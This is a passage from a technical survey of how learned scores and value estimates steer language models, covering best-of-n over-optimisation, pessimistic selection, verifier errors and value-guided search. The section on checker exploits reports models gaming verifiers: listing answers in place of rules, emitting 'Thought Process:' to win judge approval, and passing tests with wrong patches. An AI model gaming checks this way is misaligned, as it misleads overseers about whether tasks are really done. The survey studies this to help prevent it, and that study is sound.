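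A useless key did affect the model's moves. When the path to the goal ran through a locked door, the model always collected the key and opened the door. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

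Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The reconstructed maps were blurry but showed the model and the goal in roughly the right places. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed map, so they attribute many of the failures to a poor map rather than to a lack of goal-directedness. That figure probably overstates how many failures the map explains, because two of the four directions are often optimal in open space, and some wrong moves would therefore look right by chance even on an inaccurate map.

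The activations also contained information about future moves. After the model had reasoned in text, a probe could predict its next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe was much less accurate on longer plans, getting all of the next five moves right in at most 7.3% of cases, though guessing would achieve only 0.1%. The evidence that these activations drive behaviour is weaker than in Sokoban. Replacing them in a single layer did not affect the model's choices, and Arghal and colleagues had to change every layer at once to alter those choices.

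In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to Q-values. They had three language models navigate small grids, seeing only the adjacent squares, and buy products in a simulated web shop. In the grids, they defined the value of a move by how close it would bring the model to the goal on the map it had seen so far. In the shop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by sampling 40 continuations. They then trained linear probes to rank the available actions from the model's activations.

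The probes often identified the better action when the model chose a worse one. They picked a worse action than the model did in at most 1.8% of grid states and 12.7% of shop states. Luo and colleagues then steered the models by adjusting their activations in each state to favour the action that a probe picked as better.

| Model | Grid: model wrong, probe right | Grid success, before and after steering | Shop: model wrong, probe right | Shop reward, before and after steering |
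|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 14% → 30% | 43.9% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58% → 64% | 39.8% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 59% → 68% | 39.8% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

Moving the model's activations in the direction that the probe used to read values had little consistent effect on the model's choices. Copying the changes that occur naturally when an action's value changes, for example when a square on the map is blocked instead of free, worked better. Being able to read a value from a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model uses it to act.

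The probes also learned from correct answers that Luo and colleagues supplied, so they may combine information that the model itself never combines into a value. Steering with them amounts to adding an explicit maximiser, which ranks the actions and pushes the model towards the highest-ranked one. The improvements suggest that this can help even when the model's own policy doesn't use the information. But the grid results come from only 100 maps, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues also replaced moves into known obstacles with the highest-rated valid move, which may account for part of the improvement.

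## Does selecting finished answers by a learned score go wrong sooner than training on it?

Luo and colleagues added a maximiser to language models by changing their activations. Developers more often leave the model unchanged, let it write several complete answers and return the one that a reward model scores highest. This method, best-of-n sampling, uses the reward model for every question. A developer can instead use the reward model to train the language model, with a policy gradient method such as PPO, and then return a single unscored answer. Both methods raise the same imperfect score, and raising it too far can make the answers worse. This is called over-optimisation.

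### What the base model rules out

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the base model $\pi_0$ writes $n$ answers independently and the reward model picks one. Let $u$ be the chosen answer's percentile among the scores that the base model's answers usually get, from 0 to 1. If scores never tie, $u$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the KL divergence from the base model:

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

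*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, and the KL divergence is about $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with most long answers.

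The table also shows how often best-of-$n$ returns an exploit, meaning a bad answer that the reward model scores above all others, if the base model writes it once in 10,000 answers. The last column gives the highest possible win rate, where the win rate is the chance that the selected answer beats a fresh one from the base model.

| n | KL bound | Chance of returning the exploit | Highest possible win rate |
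|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.04% | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.16% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% | 99.9% |

The win rate can't exceed $n/(n+1)$, because the fresh answer has a one in $n+1$ chance of being the best of all $n+1$ answers. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from the first few samples, while the risk from a rare exploit grows almost in proportion to $n$.

Best-of-$n$ makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely, so an error that shows up only on bizarre strings of tokens does no harm if the base model never writes them. Training has no such fixed limit, because each update builds on the previous ones. If every update doubled the odds of the exploit in the table, it would make up 62% of answers after 14 updates, whereas best-of-$n$ would need about 9,700 samples per question to return it that often. Training can reinforce an exploit only after sampling it, so the base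 model still influences which errors get reinforced.

### One target, two approximations

Much of the theory treats selection and training as approximations to the same ideal policy. That policy maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model, the same trade-off as in the equivalence proof for soft Q-learning. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a reward model's score $r$, it reweights the base model's probabilities:

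$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The penalty weight $\beta$ acts as a temperature. Nobody can sample from this target directly, because computing the next token's probability would require summing over every possible continuation. PPO with a KL penalty trains a policy towards the target. Soft best-of-$n$ approximates it without training, by sampling $n$ answers and choosing one with a softmax of their scores instead of an argmax.

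Ordinary best-of-$n$ differs from the target in one important way. It uses only the order of the scores, while the target also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a base model has three possible answers, one of which is an exploit that the reward model scores far too high:

| Answer | Score | True quality | Base model | Best-of-16 | Target with β = 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 90% | 18.5% | 35.2% |
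| Good | 2 | 2 | 9% | 66.6% | 22.8% |
| Exploit | 5 | 0 | 1% | 14.9% | 41.9% |

Both methods are about equally far from the base model, with a KL divergence of roughly 1.44. But the target produces the exploit nearly three times as often as best-of-16 does, and its average true quality is 0.46, compared with 1.33 for best-of-16. Raising the exploit's score from 5 to 10 would make the target even worse and leave best-of-16 unchanged.

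According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-$n$, but it can do worse than a less accurate one in policy gradient training. Best-of-$n$ depends only on how the answers are ranked, whereas the size of a policy gradient update also depends on the gaps between their scores.

### The original measurements

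Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared selection with training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later work builds on their comparison. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for true quality. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by selecting with best-of-$n$ or by training with PPO without a KL penalty, and measured how the gold score changed.

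In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$R$ is the improvement in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty weight above) sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

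For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, best-of-$n$ does best with about 150 samples and falls to the base model's level at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Selection went wrong sooner when measured by KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the answers took far more KL divergence both to improve and to get worse. But KL divergence includes every change in the policy, even changes of wording that affect neither score. Training accumulates such changes with each update, while best-of-$n$ changes the distribution only through the ranking. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised.

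The two methods' curves looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores instead. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-$n$. So in these experiments, selection wasn't clearly more prone than reinforcement learning to exploit the proxy for a given increase in proxy score.

Larger proxy reward models and more preference data both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

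They attribute part of the shortfall to ordinary noise, as in the optimiser's curse, but think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

### What later work changed

The two formulas fit the data well, but we probably can't learn much about selection and training from their exact shapes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model, and found that they over-optimise too. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results for these methods, but a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-$n$, fitted about equally well.

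Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the base model. The average gain in true quality is then at most

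$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. No method can use them to do better than picking the best of those. Once $K$ passes roughly $\ln(pM)$, moving further from the base model can't bring any more improvement and may do harm. Ten times as much data raises this useful limit by only about 2.3.

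To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached rose in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for that proxy, but less well for the larger ones.

Aouad and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced best-of-$n$ with the exponentially reweighted target, which they approximated using 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. This suggests that the large difference in Gao and colleagues' KL curves came from the way PPO changes a policy, not from its target. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning, so they can't confirm this.

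### Does quality have to rise and then fall?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ask whether this pattern is unavoidable. They consider selection methods with a single setting, such as $n$, and require that raising it always multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that increases with the answer's score. Best-of-$n$ meets this condition, since doubling $n$ multiplies the density at percentile $u$ by $2u^n$, which grows with $u$.

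Their theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", implies that average true quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, so it may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Despite its name, the theorem doesn't imply that quality must eventually fall. It does have to fall if the very highest-scoring answers are worse than those a moderate $n$ returns, because best-of-$n$ returns almost only the highest-scoring answers when $n$ is large.

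The theorem as stated is too broad, because it covers any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose an answer's quality is 1 if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average quality of the selected answer is then 0.40 with one sample, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 50 and 0.99 with 5,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-$n$, the conclusion holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That seems a reasonable assumption for many reward models, but anyone who stops at the first peak is relying on it.

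Khalaf and colleagues recommend using the score less aggressively, which they call hedging, and compare three ways to do it: best-of-$n$ with a moderate $n$, soft best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen temperature, and their new method, Best-of-Poisson. For each question, Best-of-Poisson sets the number of samples to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$. If scores are first converted to percentiles, it nearly matches the reweighted target, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher at the same average score. It has one setting to tune, whereas soft best-of-$n$ has two.

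The HedgeTune algorithm finds the best setting from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. For soft best-of-$n$, it finds the temperature at which a higher score percentile no longer correlates with higher true quality among the selected answers. Up to that point, selecting more greedily still improves true quality.

One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that was correct except in the top 5% of scores, where its relation to true quality was reversed. From about 50 samples on, tuned soft best-of-$n$ achieved roughly 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-$n$. A difference would be expected at about that point, since 50 samples have a 92% chance of including at least one answer from the faulty top 5%.

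They also trained small proxy reward models on up to 80,000 preference labels from a larger reward model, and in some cases a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where best-of-$n$ performance peaked and then declined, hedging avoided the decline. If the proxy ranked answers badly from the start, the best setting was to ignore it and use the base model. HedgeTune needs true scores to detect either problem, which a developer might get from human raters or from a judge too expensive to use on every answer.

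### Coverage and pessimism

How many samples are worth drawing depends on how often the base model writes good answers, as well as on the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient $C$, the average of $\pi_{\text{good}}(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over answers from some better policy $\pi_{\text{good}}$. If the better policy is the base model restricted to its correct answers, and 10% of its answers are correct, $C$ is 10. With true quality between 0 and 1 and a root-mean-square reward model error of $\varepsilon$ on the base model's answers, best-of-$n$ falls short of the better policy by at most about

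$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

leaving out constants and a logarithm. The first term falls as more samples make a good answer more likely to turn up. The second comes from the $n$-fold limit on probabilities, which lets the average squared error grow at most $n$-fold and the typical error at most $\sqrt{n}$-fold.

With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expression equals 0.45 for 25 samples, 0.20 for 100 and 1.0 for 10,000. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows this way, and others in which no choice of $n$ achieves the best possible result.

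Best-of-$n$ has this problem because $n$ controls both how many answers it can find and how strongly it trusts the score. Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It aims to choose answers with probability

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight grows in proportion to the score, not exponentially, so a single extreme score has less influence. In the earlier three-answer example, setting $\beta$ to 0.23 makes $\lambda$ zero. The good answer then appears 78% of the time and the exploit 22%. Further samples make the approximation more accurate without changing how strongly it favours high scores.

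They tested this on the GSM8K maths problems with a small language model called Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model, using 8,192 samples:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

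Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the stronger ones. The comparison somewhat favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ but fixed $n$ at a very high value.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the earlier analysis judged best-of-$n$ too harshly. Doubling every score changes a reward model's squared error but not the answer best-of-$n$ picks, so they instead measure how often the reward model ranks a pair of answers wrongly, and they judge the selected answers by their win rate. By these standards, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is as good as any method can be. It still over-optimises when $n$ is too large, so they also propose a regularised version that provably doesn't get worse with more samples.

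**Penalising unfamiliar answers.** Another form of pessimism works on individual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the base model. Where its predictions are poor, the answer is probably unlike anything the reward model can judge reliably, and the method subtracts a penalty from the score. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best number of samples and then at 512:

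| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the benchmark on which Yu and colleagues had trained the network. On the other two benchmarks, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. The reward model was of so little use on those tasks that the penalty helped mainly by counteracting its scores.

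### Exploits that stay in the policy

Best-of-$n$ leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so if a developer discovers that the reward model overrates some kind of answer, replacing the reward model fixes the problem from the next response on. A policy trained on the faulty score has learned to produce such answers and goes on producing them when no reward model is running, so the developer also has to retrain the policy or return to an earlier version. Selection loses this advantage if its results become training data. Beirami and colleagues note that the Llama 2 language models were trained further on best-of-$n$ outputs.

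Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, document an exploit of this kind in released models. They gave language models logic puzzles that required them to state a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed the direction of each train. These lists passed because the checking program compared only the predicted directions with the correct ones. Models trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, used this shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, didn't.

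Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that training caused the shortcut. A training experiment by the same researchers provides more direct evidence. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the checker's reward and the true reward began to diverge after about 250 training steps. One model gave lists on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

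Learned judges can fail more dramatically. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, a language-model judge tended to approve answers that began with a phrase suggesting careful reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge sometimes accepted. The policies settled on these answers within about 170 steps.

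A learned exploit may also affect a model's behaviour beyond the task on which it was learned. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites earlier work in which reward hacking during training for a real product led to broader misalignment.

### What checking by program fixes

Many developers now replace the reward model where they can with a program, such as one that compares a final answer with the correct one or runs code against tests. Such a program doesn't have to extrapolate from human preferences, and tone or style can't affect its score unless its rules respond to them. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based maths checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer. When these checkers make a mistake, it is usually to reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

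Random mistakes do surprisingly little damage. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones with probability $\rho^-$. Its average reward is $\rho^+$ for a wrong answer and $1 - \rho^-$ for a correct one, a difference of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO's baseline cancels out $\rho^+$, leaving the learning signal multiplied by $J$ before GRPO rescales the advantages. With a 10% false-acceptance rate and a 20% false-rejection rate, 70% of the signal remains. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a model's accuracy on a maths benchmark rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. Some other models and training settings tolerated much less noise.

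A checker's mistakes are far more dangerous when the policy can learn to trigger them. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, researchers made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it. The damage a trigger did depended on the reward it brought multiplied by how often the model used it before training.

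This helps reconcile two views that *Wrong the Same Way* describes: that training is robust to a checker's mistakes, and that it amplifies them. Gupta and Joshi find that studies with random errors mostly support the first view, and studies with exploitable errors the second.

A program can also apply its rules perfectly and still test the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attack on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attack found a patch that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests. A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. A correct final answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

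Selection can exploit these gaps too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic bugs into checkers for maths, code and structured commands. Both search and a simple form of reinforcement learning found outputs that earned high rewards but were wrong. The paper recommends attacking a checker with automatically generated inputs before training begins.

The reward curve won't show the problem during training, because it rises whether the policy is getting better at the task or at getting wrong answers past the checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record doesn't help detect wrongly accepted answers. Its proposed correction relies on independently checking whether a sample of the answers is correct.

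## What happens when a learned value steers a language model step by step?

Best-of-$n$ scores answers only after the base model has finished writing them. If good answers are rare, nearly all the computation goes into bad ones. Stepwise guidance scores partial answers, so a program can drop an unpromising line of reasoning after a sentence or two. But the score affects hundreds or thousands of choices in each answer, and every choice changes what the model writes next.

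### Guidance with the true value function

Suppose a base model opens its answer to a maths problem with step A 80% of the time and step B 20% of the time. When it continues on its own, 10% of the answers that open with A are correct, compared with 60% of those that open with B. Multiplying each step's probability by its success rate gives 0.08 for A and 0.12 for B, or 40% and 60% after rescaling. These are the shares of A and B among the base model's correct answers. A program that repeats this calculation at every step writes only correct answers, in the same proportions as they occur among the base model's correct answers.

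The method works for any target that multiplies the base model's probabilities by a weight $\tau(y)$. The weight could be 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, or $\exp(r/\beta)$, as in the KL-regularised target. The value of a partial answer $y_{1:h}$ is the average weight of the base model's continuations:

$$V(y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\tau(y) \mid y_{1:h}\right]$$

The target's probability for the next step is then

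$$\pi^*(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1}) = \pi_0(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{V(y_{1:h})}{V(y_{1:h-1})}$$

Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer cancels every value except the first and the last. The first is the same for all answers and the last is $\tau(y)$, so each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\tau(y)$, which matches the target.

Using values at each step can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability and the target is a string without any c. Drawing complete 100-letter strings until one has no c would take about $4 \times 10^{17}$ attempts on average. A program with the true values can reject each c as it appears, so it needs an average of 1.5 attempts per letter, or 150 in total.

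Reweighting can earn more reward than taking the step with the highest value. Suppose two openings are equally likely. Every continuation of the first scores 0.6, while half the continuations of the second score 1 and the other half 0. The openings have values of 0.6 and 0.5, so a greedy program picks the first and scores 0.6. A program that reweights picks the second 45% of the time, after which it always takes a continuation that scores 1, so it averages 0.78. The greedy program scores lower because V is the expected score if the base model continues without guidance. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, even with exact values, methods designed to maximise reward can earn less of it than methods designed to sample.

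### How a small error builds up

Calculating true values usually takes too much compute, so developers train a critic to estimate them, commonly on the results of letting the base model finish many partial answers.

In the letter example, suppose the critic overrates every partial string that ends in a by 10%. The program then writes a with probability $1.1/2.1$, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. A string of 100 letters contains 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, a difference of only half a standard deviation. A string of 10,000 letters contains 5,238 on average instead of 5,000, a difference of nearly five standard deviations. Almost every long string that the program writes would therefore contain far more a's than is normal under the target distribution.

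All these strings still avoid c, so the error distorts the mix of answers without making any of them wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues give another example, in which the error lowers the score. Each token is 0 or 1, and the target would make 73% of them 1s. The critic's estimates are all within a factor of two of the truth, but they are one token late, meaning that each partial answer gets the value that was correct before the latest token. The critic therefore rates both possible next tokens equally, and the program writes 50% 1s, as it would with no critic.

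The critic's errors may not cancel in practice. They should cancel under the exact formula, where each value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. But the program rescales the probabilities by the critic's average value for the possible next steps, which may not match the critic's value for the current text. In the letter example, that average is the same whether the last letter was a or b, so the extra 10% never cancels.

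The errors don't build up if the critic is consistent, meaning that its values are exactly right for some other target. Values derived from a language model's own probabilities are automatically consistent, but training a critic by regression doesn't guarantee consistency. Rohatgi and colleagues think this explains an earlier finding that values derived from probabilities guide text generation better than values learned by regression.

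### Letting the program delete text

The late critic does have useful information, but it arrives after the program has chosen the token. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm, VGB, that can go back. It moves at random through the tree of partial answers, adding a next step $y_{h+1}$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y_{h+1} \mid y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h+1})$, where $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate, and deleting the latest step with probability proportional to $\hat V(y_{1:h})$. It also stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires.

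In the letter example, half the moves in the middle of a string are deletions when the program uses true values. When the critic overrates a, the program writes a more often than b, but also deletes more often after an a (51.2% of moves) than after a b (48.8%). The overestimate makes both moves more likely, so its effects cancel.

In the long run, how often the program visits a finished answer $y$ depends only on the weight of the link between that answer and the text one step shorter, which is $\pi_0(y)\hat V(y)$. If the developer can score finished answers exactly, then $\hat V(y) = \tau(y)$ and the finished answers appear in the target proportions, however wrong the critic is about partial answers. Those errors affect only how long the program takes to reach the target proportions.

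If the critic is always within a factor of $1+\varepsilon of the true value, the number of moves needed grows as $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ for answers of $H$ steps. The program may stop on an unfinished answer and have to restart, which raises the total to about $H^3$. A known modification brings it back to $H^2$. For an answer of 1,000 steps, $H^2$ is a million, while ordinary guidance takes 1,000 steps.

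Learned critics are rarely accurate everywhere. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for critics that are accurate on average over answers from the target. Accuracy on the base model's usual answers isn't enough for any efficient method. This is a problem because critics are commonly trained on the base model's answers, which include few good ones if good answers are rare.

They ran several tests:

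- On the letter task with trained critics, VGB stayed closer to the target than ordinary guidance did, and its advantage grew with the length of the string.
- A small transformer had to complete strings of nested brackets of a kind that was rare in its training data. No setting of two common guidance methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.
- A language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python code. VGB's error in the distribution of their lengths was 70, compared with 92 for ordinary guidance. On the types of object tested and the share of distinct test cases, the two methods were about equal.
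- The same model wrote sentences without the letter e, and another language model judged the VGB versions more coherent.

These are small tasks, and VGB usually needed more computation. To save time, each run stopped at its first finished answer, a shortcut that the theorem doesn't cover and that can bias the results.

### Beam search and the solutions it discards

Most guided reasoning uses beam search. The program keeps $b$ partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, scores all the results, keeps the best $b$ and permanently discards the rest.

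Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this kind of search with repeated sampling, in which a model writes complete solutions without guidance. They used two 7-billion-parameter language models and two kinds of learned score, an outcome verifier and a process reward model. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct.

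With one solution per problem, search was well ahead. On GSM8K, the process reward model raised coverage by more than 20 points. But repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, a set of competition problems, repeated sampling overtook the outcome verifier at only four solutions. The table shows beam search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, for one of the language models:

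| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

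Search did worse even though it used more computation, sampling eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept. The process reward model's results may be unusually poor, because its public training data was noisy and lacked some labels.

Coverage matters when a program can check every solution, as with formal proofs. But when someone wants a single answer, the system has to choose one, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure how often the chosen answer was right. Beam search tends to finish with several variations on one idea, which lowers coverage even if the idea is good. Yu and colleagues' results therefore show that wide searches discard routes to the right answer, but not that the chosen answers are worse.

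The verifier caused most of the failures. Yu and colleagues examined searches that kept eight of 64 candidates and tested each candidate by having the model finish it several times. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the search at some step discarded all the candidates that could have led to the right answer.

They then replaced the eight top-scoring candidates with eight drawn at random from a softmax over the scores, and the search kept a workable candidate more often in every setting. At a temperature of 10, the improvement was 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on the hardest unfamiliar problems. This verifier's scores estimate probabilities, so they should lie between 0 and 1. At that temperature, a candidate scoring 1 is only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one scoring 0, so choosing almost at random worked better than following the ranking. Independent errors of equal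 spread can't explain this, because the top eight would then be at least as likely as a random eight to include a workable candidate. More likely, similar candidates share the same errors, so one overrated idea can fill all eight places.

### How wide should the search be?

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of the answers that beam search returned. Dalal and Hallak had also worked on the study in which search harmed Atari agents. At beam width $k$, the search extends each of $k$ partial solutions in $k$ ways and chooses among the $k^2$ candidates. At width 1 there is only one candidate, so there is no selection. The test set had 5,975 questions in ten subjects, from maths to medicine.

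They compared two scores. One was perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text, and here the search preferred text that the model found predictable. The other was a process reward model's rating of the latest step. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Model | Score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
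| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

Dalal and colleagues explain the difference with the optimiser's curse. They assume that one candidate is right, that its true quality is $\Delta$ higher than that of the others, and that all scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. Search should then help only up to

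$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

candidates, which is roughly the point at which the highest wrong score is expected to exceed the right candidate's score.

Search can still beat a random pick with more than $\hat n$ candidates, so this formula doesn't show when search becomes harmful. If $\Delta = \sigma$, the formula gives $\hat n \approx 2.6$. Width 2 has four candidates, and under the same assumptions the right one gets the top score 55% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. With 16 candidates, the figures are 26% and 6%, so the search usually picks a wrong candidate but still does better than a random pick. The earlier swapping argument guarantees this advantage whenever errors are independent and equally spread.

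The losses under perplexity must therefore have another cause. Some may be due to chance, since Llama's fall of 5.4 points is about 1.5 standard errors and Mistral's fall of 3.9 is about 1.2, if the averages are treated as independent. Perplexity may also be systematically wrong, for instance by favouring bland or repetitive reasoning. The results also don't confirm the formula, because Dalal and colleagues never measured $\Delta$ or $\sigma$ and inferred each score's useful width from its results.

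They also looked at 25 biology questions that the model got right without search and wrong with a search of width 4. The wrong solutions consistently had better perplexity scores than the right ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that selects for a score will usually end with a good score whether or not the answer is right.

Their practical advice doesn't depend on the formula. A developer can test width 2 against width 1 on a small set of questions and, if width 2 does no better, work on the score before trying a wider search.

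### Beam search on a model's own probabilities

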